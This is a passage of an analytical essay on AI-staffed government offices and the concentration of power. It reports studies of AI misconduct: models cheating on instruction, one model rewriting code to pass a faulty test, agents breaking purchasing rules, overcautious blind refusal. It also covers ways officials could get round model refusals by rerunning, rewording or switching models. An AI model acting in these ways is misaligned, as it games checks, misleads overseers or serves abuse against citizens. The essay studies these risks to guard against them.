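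Whether passport work can be automated without concentrating power depends on what conditions a government attaches to getting a passport. In the 1950s the US State Department refused passports to people it suspected of being communists, including the painter Rockwell Kent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Congress had not given the department that power. The clerical work was much the same for Kent as for anyone else, but officials had added a judgment about his politics. An automated office should therefore send any refusal on such grounds to a named person who must give reasons.

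Links to other databases can lead to wrong decisions even when every rule is public. Americans who owe more than $2,500 in child support cannot get a passport. The passport office has no discretion and receives the names from the agencies that track the debts. If one of those agencies miscalculated debts as Robodebt did, the passport office would refuse the wrong people even though it applied its own rule correctly. Whoever checks the outcomes therefore has to be able to trace the data to its source.

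Audit selection is harder to fix because there is a good reason to keep the criteria secret. If the tax office announced that it examined every expense claim above £5,000, many people would claim £4,900. Publishing the rule after a few years would come too late to be much help to the person under audit. A legislature could approve the criteria in private, so that at least someone outside the tax office had agreed to them.

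A public lottery would meet every condition, because chance would choose whom to pursue and anyone could check the draw. But the hypothetical tax office would find only 10,000 breaches a year this way, half as many as it would with auditors who are twice as good as chance.

The office could instead choose a tenth of its audits by lottery. The 20,000 random audits would find about 1,000 breaches and the 180,000 selected by the system would find about 18,000, so the total would fall only from 20,000 to 19,000. An outside inspector could then compare the system's selections with the random audits. Suppose donors to the opposition make up 1% of filers. The lottery would pick about 200 of them, and a selection that ignored politics might pick around 1,800. If the system had picked 9,000, the inspector could check whether the 200 donors audited at random had broken the rules more often than other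 filers audited at random. Donors may be richer and have more complicated returns, so a higher number would not prove persecution, but the tax office would have to explain it to someone who could examine the files.

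## What changes when every worker is a copy of one model

An inspector can expose biased selection by comparing the tax office's audits with a random draw, but only after the audits have happened. In an office staffed by people, an auditor might have objected before the first letter went out. AI auditors would probably all be *copies*, meaning instances of one AI model with the same training and usually the same instructions.

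### Growing without hiring

To audit all 20 million filers at 40 audits per auditor, the hypothetical tax office would need 500,000 auditors, a hundred times its present staff. Parliament would have to fund their salaries, and enough people would have to accept the jobs. Hiring them would take years, giving journalists and opposition parties time to ask what the new auditors were for. An office staffed by copies of one model would only have to buy more computing. Parliament would keep some control because the office would still need a budget, but a larger computing contract attracts much less attention than hiring half a million people.

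A director could also expand the office for just a week, starting 10,000 extra copies on Monday and switching them off on Friday, with no former employees left who might later testify. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. The estimate is for systems that surpass human experts and need no more computation than a human brain, so it is weak evidence about the assistants that renew licences today.

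Copying also changes how an office receives orders. Suppose the director wants auditors to treat missing receipts as fraud instead of carelessness. In a human office, she sends a memo to 5,000 people. Some apply it strictly, some argue with it, and one may pass it to a newspaper. If the auditors are copies, she edits one line in the instructions that every instance reads at the start of a case. Every audit that begins after that follows the new line, and she can delete it before anyone outside notices. Investigators might then have no evidence of the change unless the system keeps old instructions in a log she can't alter. Such a log would be better evidence than the memories of 5,000 auditors.

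### Fifty auditors and fifty copies

Suppose a minister orders audits of 2,000 political opponents, which takes 50 auditors. Each auditor has a 2% chance of refusing the order or reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Auditing 8,000 opponents takes 200 auditors, and the chance that they all comply falls to about 2%.

If the workers are copies that all answer alike, they make only one decision between them, so the chance that they all comply is 98% however many there are.

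| Opponents to audit | Workers needed | All comply, if each decides independently | All comply, if every copy answers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 36% | 98% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 2% | 98% |

Copies refuse orders as often as people do on average, but they don't decide independently. If ministers in 100 countries each order 50 auditors to carry out 2,000 audits, and 2% of auditors refuse, there are 100 refusals among the 5,000 auditors. With human auditors, those refusals are spread over about 64 countries. With copies, all 50 auditors refuse in two countries and none refuse in the other 98.

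The calculation assumes that one objection is enough to stop the order. That is fair if the auditor tells a newspaper or a court, but if the auditor quietly declines, the minister will just ask someone else. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect government AI systems to report nothing by default, because agencies will build them to keep secrets. They point out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because employees and officers spoke up. A copy that refuses without telling anybody may therefore protect the opponents less than a human auditor who refuses just as often.

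Human auditors aren't fully independent either. They fear the same boss, and the minister can pick the ones he trusts, so the true figure for 50 people is probably higher than 36%.

Copies also differ a little in their behavior. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a copy may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. If a copy's 2% chance of refusing came entirely from this randomness, 50 copies would be as likely to block the order as 50 independent people. The 98% figure applies when the uncertainty is about the model itself, with one in 50 of the models the office might have bought refusing the order every time.

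Real systems presumably lie somewhere between. Suppose the copies are equally likely to all answer alike or to answer independently. The minister then succeeds 67% of the time with 50 copies and 50% of the time with 200. Adding more copies never lowers the figure below 49%, whereas with independent workers it keeps falling towards zero. So most of the protection against very large abuses can disappear even if the copies don't always answer alike.

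### Barak's tax agency

Workers can only object to an order's purpose if they can tell what it is. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, raised this problem in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He imagined AI systems replacing the staff of the IRS, and thought current models were arguably able, or nearly able, to do much of the work. The agency's leaders could then open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-behaved AI agent might have no way to know that its target had been picked for political reasons, because it would see only its task and wouldn't follow the news after work as a human official does.

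A human tax auditor whose 40 files all belonged to opposition donors might recognise a few names or compare notes with her colleagues. An AI instance that opens a single return learns at most that the filer gave money to a party, and an honest selection would include some donors too. The evidence of persecution is the pattern across thousands of files, which no instance sees unless somebody shows it the whole list.

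Replies to Barak's post raised the same problem about his own company, which had just agreed to supply AI to the American defence department. One commenter argued that mass surveillance could look exactly like ordinary data analysis, so the company could detect it only from patterns of use, and doubted that it could do this in classified work. Barak agreed that the company would need different methods from those it used against biological weapons or hacking. But he thought the same process of testing and safeguards would help, and that the scale of mass surveillance makes it harder to hide, because the abuser has to escape detection many times. He also noted that AI can increase oversight as well as surveillance. A second system that read every audit file in the country could spot a run of donors in minutes, if someone other than the minister oversaw it.

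### How often AI systems comply

Where the purpose of an order is plain, researchers can measure how often people and AI systems follow it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, using a game in which a person sees ten rolls of a die and reports the results. Each point reported earns one cent, so players can earn more by lying. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for delegating the reporting, once to a human agent and once to an AI system. The researchers paid 975 other people to follow these instructions and gave the same instructions to GPT-4. They later added GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

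When instructed to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. About half of the human agents reported honestly instead, although this cost them money. Giving the models the instructions written for people, and people the ones written for models, made no real difference.

The team then repeated the comparison with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. The AI systems complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests to cheat at dice. Human agents complied with 25% to 40% of such requests across the two experiments.

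Warnings helped, but unevenly. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating at dice. A flat prohibition on misreporting the die worked best. The researchers added it to the end of each person's instructions. In a tax office the director writes those instructions, so the prohibition would protect taxpayers from her only if somebody else added it and she could not remove it.

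Köbis and colleagues also found that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine, especially when their instructions could be vague. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People seem to find it easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to spell it out. A minister could likewise ask an AI-run tax office to "prioritise high-risk networks" without mentioning donors in writing.

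These experiments used strangers recruited online, with a few cents at stake. A real auditor who refuses may lose a career, so the human refusal rates are probably higher than they would be in a government office. The models tested are also old, and tests published in 2026 had more varied results.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6% of the requests in which the user would take power from another party. The requests mentioned no illegal methods, and many concerned ordinary ambitions, so a model that helped did nothing obviously wrong. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and counted only the first answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would obey an unlawful order.

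Average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% for the most willing model to 35.1% for the least willing, so an agency's choice of model could decide how much resistance its leaders meet. Models also refused power grabs more often when the target was larger, from 13.8% of the time for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society. An AI-run agency naturally carries out a campaign against a large group one person at a time, so each copy would receive a request against an individual, the kind that models refuse least.

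*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on programming tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, each time by rewriting its solution to satisfy the faulty test. Cheating depended far more on the model than on the particular run, which is close to what the calculation about copies assumes, although GPT-5.6 Sol did not cheat in 17 runs. The same model had never chosen the dishonest shortcut when it answered 200 written dilemmas, so an agency that tested it only by asking what it would do would have expected it not to cheat.

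Pressure from a manager can have a similar effect in office work. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) documented cases in which AI purchasing agents broke a rule to buy from certified vendors when doing so would save the company money. It attributes these violations partly to training that rewards a model both for helping its user and for staying within limits, but doesn't stop the first aim from overriding the second. An AI auditor under orders to raise revenue would face a similar conflict.

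### Shared errors

Copies also make the same honest mistakes. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on one system, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two employers choosing from the same applicants, each using either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. Both employers may have reason to pick the algorithm, yet together they can hire worse people than if both had used recruiters, because the second employer no longer independently assesses the applicants the first passed over.

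When every employer screens applicants with the same model, they can all reject the same person for the same reason. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that systems trained on shared data tended to fail the same individuals. The effect could be worse in a public service, because a person can change employers more easily than governments. If the offices for benefits, housing and tax all ran one model that misread an unusual family arrangement, the family could lose out at all three.

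Using copies of one model also weakens appeals. Suppose a passport office makes 5,000 errors and everyone affected asks for a review. If the reviewer is 99.9% accurate and errs independently, about five wrong decisions would remain. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that made the decisions, with the same files and instructions, nearly all 5,000 could remain. The office would still accurately report that it had reviewed every complaint.

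In PowerBench, Martorell and colleagues translated their English requests into seven other languages and found that models tended to refuse noticeably more in some languages than in others. The languages with more refusals differed from model to model, so the biases largely cancelled out across the whole group. In an office that uses only one model, nothing offsets that model's bias, and people who write in one language could be refused more often than their neighbours for years.

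The usual remedy is to buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for critical government systems. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

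Using several suppliers would do little to stop the minister either, unless their models refuse fairly often. If five independent models share the audits of his opponents and each has a 2% chance of refusing, all five comply about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for a single model. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, all five comply about 33% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model. Adding suppliers helps only if the minister needs all five models to comply. If he is allowed to move the whole job to any model that accepts it, having five to choose from makes his task easier.

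### When refusal is copied

Copying a model multiplies whatever it does, including its refusals. A large human staff does little to protect a small group, such as leading journalists, from a minister who orders audits to target them, because he needs only a few willing auditors. If every auditor is a copy of a model that reliably refuses such orders, he can find none. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, which suggests that a model can be very consistent, at least in programming.

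The model has to refuse consistently, though. Suppose it refuses an improper audit in 98% of runs and complies in the other 2% by chance. A human auditor who refuses remembers the request, but an official can delete a refused run and start another. After 50 attempts at the same file, the chance that at least one run has complied is 64%. This is the same calculation as for the 50 auditors, but here it favours the minister. The agency could prevent this by locking a file after the first refusal and sending it to an outside reviewer.

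A minister could also get around the refusals by rewording the order, hiding its purpose or changing the model. He would have to deceive or replace many people to do the same with human staff, but with copies of one model he can do it by changing a few lines of text or a contract.

Copies of one model may also all refuse the wrong things. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model that is cautious about breaking rules is not necessarily ready to resist authority. In an AI-run service, it might refuse to help a citizen get around an unlawful demand and then carry out the demand itself. Copied refusals can also thwart voters. If a newly elected government lawfully changed the rules for benefits and the model treated the change as discrimination, every benefits office in the country would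 stop work at once, whereas with human staff a few people would object and cause some delay.

### Law-following AI

One proposal is to use the law to decide what copies should refuse to do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within legal limits. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be too damaging to their principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. Henchmen therefore have no reason to obey the law when they are unlikely to be caught.

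O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. Developers would have to design agents that keep to those duties even when someone orders them not to. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal gives priority to constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules against injuring others. It doesn't require perfect obedience to every regulation, and it would let an agent take some legal risk where it is unclear what the law requires.

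Proponents of law-following AI argue that the case for it is strongest in government, where punishment works least well. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. If the design worked, every copy would refuse an open order to audit the opposition's donors, however many copies the government ran. The proposal depends on how well models can reason about law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while a later OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades in 2025.

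Applying contested law is harder than passing an exam. More than 40 scholars at the workshop discussed whether an agent should follow the words of a statute or its purpose, and how strictly it should apply rules that people rarely obey to the letter. A law-following agent could decide by predicting how a court would rule. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an agent that predicted perfectly would have kept demanding full repayment until October 2019, because the highest court upheld those demands until then. In Australia, by contrast, an agent that read the Social Security Act might have rejected Robodebt's averaging at the start, as the department's lawyers did in 2014.

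A government can also try to settle doubtful law in its own favour. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the United States needs to reform the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, to prevent it from approving harmful uses of AI through biased opinions. If every copy accepted the office's opinions as authoritative, the president would need to persuade only the lawyers who write them.

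Even when the law is clear, an AI agent may lack the context to recognize an abuse. In Barak's example, each audit is lawful on its own, and only the reason for choosing the target makes it an abuse. *Law-Following AI* discusses how a court might attribute intent to an AI agent, for instance from its instructions or its written reasoning. But the agent in the tax office has no improper intent, and the unlawful motive belongs to a minister with whom it has no contact. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing law may not cover acts that are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A partial remedy would be to require every audit file to include a written reason for selecting the target. An official hiding a political motive would then have to write thousands of false reasons, or order an AI system to write them, and an inspector could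 check a sample.

It is also hard to prove that an agent follows the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break European Union law while carrying out ordinary requests. It does not cover multi-step tasks, and in its weakest category the agent used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats whether developers can build agents that regard the law as binding as an open question, because agents often find ways to pass a test without doing what it is meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's flawless answers to the written dilemmas show how misleading a test can be, even if the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

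Whoever trains the model decides in practice which laws it follows and how strictly. Forethought describes a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks, and a judiciary that gives in to pressure. A developer could also train in a loyalty hidden from the buyer. In countries without free courts, the law itself may be the danger, because every law-following copy would obey a law against helping dissidents.

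Refusals can reflect a state's interests without any such law. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested this with pairs of requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. If a model helps to plan a protest against one government but refuses when the request names another, politics is influencing its refusals. An examiner who tried only one version of each request would miss this, as would one whom the minister had appointed to find nothing wrong.

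## How AI could let the centre coordinate a large service

A director can fail to get what she wants even from staff who never refuse an order, because the order may be distorted before it reaches them, or she may not know enough about their work to give a sensible one. Both problems get worse as an organisation grows, so a very large service has usually been hard for the person in charge to direct precisely.

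### Control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson measured a superior's control as the fraction of her intentions that a subordinate carries out. If each of six layers preserves 90% of what the layer above intended, 53% (0.9^6) of the original intentions reach the people who do the work, and the other 47% is the *control loss*. At 99% per layer, 94% get through, so a small improvement at each layer makes a large difference at the bottom.

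Suppose each manager in the invented tax office can supervise nine people. With 5,000 auditors, the director would need four layers, and 66% of her intention would reach the auditors. With 500,000, she would need six layers, and 53% would reach them. A hundred times as many auditors would therefore do only about 80 times as much of what she wanted. Williamson thought losses of this kind explain why firms cannot grow without limit.

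Much of the loss occurs even when everyone shares the director's aims. Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on a story or a picture one after another. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a cat, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) recount in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Reports passed up to the director become distorted in the same way, and a director who takes on more offices has less time for each.

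Officials often have aims of their own. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs argued that they interpret orders to suit themselves and send up reports that make things look better than they are. As Haeffele and Hobson explain in *Inside Leviathan*, Gordon Tullock, a public choice economist who had spent nine years in the US State Department, compared the result to a game of "whispering down the lane". Tullock concluded that some tasks are administratively impossible, because a hierarchy large enough to carry them out is too large to coordinate. If he was right, some abuses must have been impossible for the same reason.

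Economists have disagreed about whether the losses must add up. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that they need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, and also reject a similar argument about monitoring on the grounds that a copy of a message can never be more faithful than the original. That is true of messages, but a director who inspects the finished work can compare it with what she first asked for, without relying on the layers in between. Downs thought leaders needed ways to bypass their own managers for this reason, and Tullock recommended unannounced checks. Such checks were expensive because somebody had to read the files.

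AI could reduce control loss in both ways. Copies of a model can process the director's instruction directly, so it passes through one step instead of six. If that step preserves 90% of what she meant, only 10% is lost, though every copy may misinterpret the same 10%. Another AI system could then check every finished file and flag any work that differs from what she asked for.

Easier monitoring has enlarged governments before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), by Samuel Hammond, cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Where politicians could not easily monitor their agents, they relied on small organisations of people they trusted. As monitoring became easier, the bureaucracy grew. The research draws on the fact that railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times,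 which makes it better evidence than a simple comparison of large and small states. However, officials in 1900 still had to read the telegrams and decide how to respond.

### Knowledge that headquarters lacks

Friedrich Hayek raised a different problem in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a central planner with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no planner could get the information. Much of it is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge are scattered across the country, and it would often be out of date by the time they reported it.

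Hayek was writing about markets, but a tax office has the same difficulty. An auditor in a fishing port knows that storms kept the boats in harbour for most of March, so a skipper's low income looks plausible to her. An official at headquarters who doesn't know about the storms would suspect evasion. The director could ask for reports on local conditions, but she would have to know to ask about the weather. The auditor may also be unable to put some of what she knows into words, such as how an honest but nervous bookkeeper behaves. Even if every auditor could write everything down, the director could not read 5,000 reports before making a decision.

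The American Interest (2013) argues that the need to delegate grows with an organisation's size and complexity, and gives the example of the US Army, which adopted "mission orders" after the Vietnam War. These orders state what the commander wants to achieve and let the subordinate choose the method. Even an organisation as hierarchical as an army therefore gives discretion to people with local knowledge. A government that could move that knowledge to the centre would have less reason to delegate.

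### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what would remain of Hayek's argument if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a franchise. The three first agree on who will own the cafés, then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then share the proceeds, and anyone who could do well alone can bargain for more. A manager who owns her café still has a business if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to make the effort.

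The model divides the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, under which each of the three parties receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every possible order of arrival. In three of the six orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and can add only what she produces without it. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining two, she arrives last, when everything is in place regardless of who owns it, so those orders do not affect the comparison.

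The rest depends on two numbers. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it directs only hers. The *local autonomy parameter*, α, is the share of the value of her extra effort that she could still produce without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds £60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owns the café and α is 0.5, she gets £25, which is a sixth of the £60 plus half of the £30 she could produce alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone and gets only a sixth of the coordinated value, which is £20 when λ is 2 and £30 when λ is 3. She therefore makes less effort than she would as owner when λ is 2, but more when λ is 3.

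In general, central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So if the condition holds, central ownership gives everyone a stronger incentive and must produce more.

| Local autonomy (α) | Central ownership does better if λ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still do better at a lower λ, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

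Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge. In their model, a café is worthless without somebody who knows its customers. If managers cannot pass that knowledge on, owning the second café does not help headquarters in its dealings with the first manager, because headquarters still lacks the second manager's knowledge. If headquarters owned both cafés, the managers would lose their fallback and headquarters would gain nothing, so the managers should own them.

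A limit on headquarters' attention has a similar effect. If there are N identical local managers and headquarters can handle only K of their cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α at 0.1, λ must exceed 5.5 if headquarters can handle 20 of them, but only 1.1 if it can handle all 100.

### What AI changes

In the model, AI turns local knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy, and it also raises K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways knowledge moves. Software can read old paper records. AI can learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work, even when the workers can't explain what they do. It can also find patterns nobody knew about, for example in fraud. In the tax office, a system that combined weather reports, fuel purchases and landing records might work out, without asking the auditor, that the boats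 had stayed in harbour.

AI increases the centre's capacity to process information because a model can take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once and search far larger collections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that a person's conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. They also point out that coordinating through a centre takes fewer lines of communication. If 100 offices each dealt directly with the other 99, they would need 9,900 lines, counting each direction, whereas 100 would connect them all to headquarters.

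Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system that told each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson's earlier research also found that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

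The two company histories support the argument better than the market shares do. In both, headquarters took over decisions that local managers used to make, which is the effect the model predicts. A rise in market share could have many other causes, and a large chain may still leave its managers plenty of freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that all of this technology is much older than the AI in the model.

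Several forces may favour decentralisation. People may remain better at reading facial expressions or handling rare cases for which there is little data. Distance matters when a decision cannot wait, as with a rover on Mars, whose signals take at least four minutes to travel to Earth and back. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. Competition law, data protection and professional licensing can forbid centralisation, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence.

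Hitzig and Brynjolfsson expect most of these exceptions to shrink. In slides for the workshop where they presented the paper, they called the objection about rare cases and physical skills fair, but said it went against the workshop's premise that AI would become transformative. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on an assumption about future AI. If AI systems still do badly on unusual cases, the paper's model implies that those cases should be left to somebody local.

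### From cafés to government offices

The model includes α because ownership motivates café managers, but officials work for promotion, for pride or to serve the public. The head of a regional tax office owns nothing she could take with her and can't threaten to collect taxes on her own account. If the model is taken literally, her α would be zero, and the slightest gain from coordination would justify running everything from the capital. The formula leaves out the possibility that centralisation weakens officials' motives too, since someone who only carries out instructions has little reason to learn what her town needs.

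It is also hard to estimate λ. A franchise can tell from its sales whether coordination helped. Part of Downs's definition of a bureau is that no market puts a value on most of what it produces, so a bureau lacks this test. If a ministry claimed that directing all its job centres from one place had doubled the value of their work, nobody could check the claim against sales.

The account of information does carry over. Knowledge that AI can copy reaches a minister as easily as it reaches a franchise, and AI increases the number of offices that either can direct. But the model includes only the gains to headquarters and managers. Taxpayers, unlike café customers, cannot go elsewhere if coordination makes the service worse. For a minister, a campaign of audits against the opposition's donors might have a very high λ, because it works far better if every office takes part at once.

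Elected local governments are more like the café owners. A city with its own taxes and voters can carry on without the ministry's help, so it has something like a high α. This independence is usually set in law, and efficiency is only one of the reasons. Switzerland leaves a great deal to its 26 cantons partly because its regions did not want to be ruled from one place. That objection would remain even if a central system could run the cantons' services more cheaply.

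Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on how accountable those in power are. For an AI-run public service, that means asking who could stop the centre once it can coordinate everything. Separate agencies have often helped to provide that check.

### Linking agencies' records

The tax office has records of what people earn and, in some countries, which causes they give to. The health service has records of their illnesses, the border agency of their travel, and the benefits office of who lives with them. As long as each agency keeps its own records, a minister who wanted a full picture of a critic would need the heads of all four to hand over a file, and any of them could refuse. Once the records are linked, he may need the cooperation of only the person who controls access to the link. By the definition used here, linking the records concentrates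 power even if the minister never uses them.

Legislators have sometimes created these barriers deliberately. In 1976, after Nixon's attempts to use tax records against his opponents, Congress made American tax returns confidential and specified who could see them. Governments can also remove them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" and open their unclassified records to designated officials. The next month the treasury secretary agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities. The acting head of the IRS decided to leave, possibly in protest, but the agreement went ahead.

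AI makes separate records easier to combine. Older systems needed a shared identity number or a clerk to match two differently spelled names to one person, while a language model can compare names, addresses and handwritten notes. Agencies also keep more information than they used to. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, explain that governments once reduced each case to a few fixed entries and threw the rest away. Governments can now keep whole interviews and videos, and search them years later for things nobody was looking for at the time. An agency will find it much harder to keep a promise to use information for only one purpose when that information could serve so many others.

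Linked records also let agencies act together without knowing it. Suppose 200,000 taxpayers have given money to the opposition. With tax records alone, the minister can have them audited. Linked records might show that 10,000 of them also have a business licence due for renewal, a disability claim or a husband on a visa. Each agency could receive a list of names for "extra checks" and apply its own rules strictly, without seeing that the lists had a common source.

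Keeping records apart can be dangerous too. Dunleavy and Margetts describe how social workers, doctors and police officers may each know something worrying about a child, but use different criteria for when to act or tell the others. If they shared what they knew, they might be able to stop the abuse. Dunleavy and Margetts think that pooling records works well only when citizens can see that it is legitimate and serves their interests. They count Robodebt, which compared tax and benefit records, among the efforts that did not meet these conditions.

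Agencies can sometimes cooperate without pooling their data. A benefits office that needs to know whether a claimant earns less than £15,000 could ask the tax office for a yes or a no, without seeing the figure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple let health authorities notify people who had been near an infected person, but did not let them build a central register of names. Estonia lets citizens see which authorities have looked at their records. A determined government could still change any of these systems, but engineers, courts or citizens could notice the change.

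### How AI could strengthen local offices

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. A café franchise's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work follows a manual. If AI gave a café manager that expertise, she might not need the franchise. Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do work that once took whole departments, and that AI seems to be spreading quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI.

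Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge may move both ways, but think the centre will still have the advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb replies that platforms can coordinate without taking over. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers sophisticated tools and leaves the business decisions to them. His argument is strong for businesses, which can leave a platform, but weaker for a regional tax office, which depends on headquarters for its legal authority as well as its expertise. Even if its auditors have excellent AI assistants, headquarters still decides whom they audit.

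A town council has more to gain. It may have the legal power to write its own planning rules but rely on the ministry's model rules because it can't afford lawyers. AI could let it write its own. Goldfarb also warns that spreading powerful tools has its own dangers, including cyberattacks and misinformation.

Dunleavy and Margetts expect governments to centralise some functions and devolve others, a model they call "intelligent centre, devolved delivery". A central agency would hold the data and employ the scarce AI specialists, while local bodies would provide in-person services. They point to online retailers, which track millions of orders centrally and leave the final delivery to local drivers. They also think that digital technology increasingly calls Hayek's objections into question for medium-sized countries like Britain and Japan, and less so for very large ones like the United States,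 China and India.

The model disperses power only if local bodies make some of the decisions. If the tax office's central system chose all 200,000 audits and local auditors only visited the addresses, the centre would still hold the power. Dunleavy and Margetts want the centre to do more research, give out free software and stop dictating to local governments. They say governments have been slow to do this, and they think the changes will take two decades or more.

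Hammond uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to argue that AI could make the state either larger or smaller. Coase held that companies do work themselves when bargaining with outsiders and supervising them would cost too much. On this view, governments run many services for the same reason. If AI makes contracts easier to draw up and supervise, people could arrange for themselves some of what the state now does. Rules could also become far more detailed while the bureaucracy shrank, because software would handle compliance automatically.

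Hammond expects liberal governments to lose ground overall to the rest of society, because private companies adopt AI faster and constitutions restrict them less. This shift could push a country out of the "narrow corridor" between anarchy and despotism. He imagines a lie detector that is almost never wrong. The American constitution protects suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly use the detector on a recording of a worker's face. A smaller state would not make that worker freer. Hammond's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that power will collect in government than to expect it to spread widely.

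### Citizens' own agents

AI may also help individual citizens press their claims. Downs argued that requests for a free service always rise until they use up the capacity of the agency that provides it, so the agency discourages people with delays and long forms. These obstacles ration the service without anyone refusing a request. They also give the government some power over people who are legally entitled to help but give up before they get it.

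In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether his house was in the right band for council tax, a British property tax. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered to investigate further. He stopped it there, but believes it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12 pence. He expects agents to remove the friction that keeps many people from claiming or appealing.

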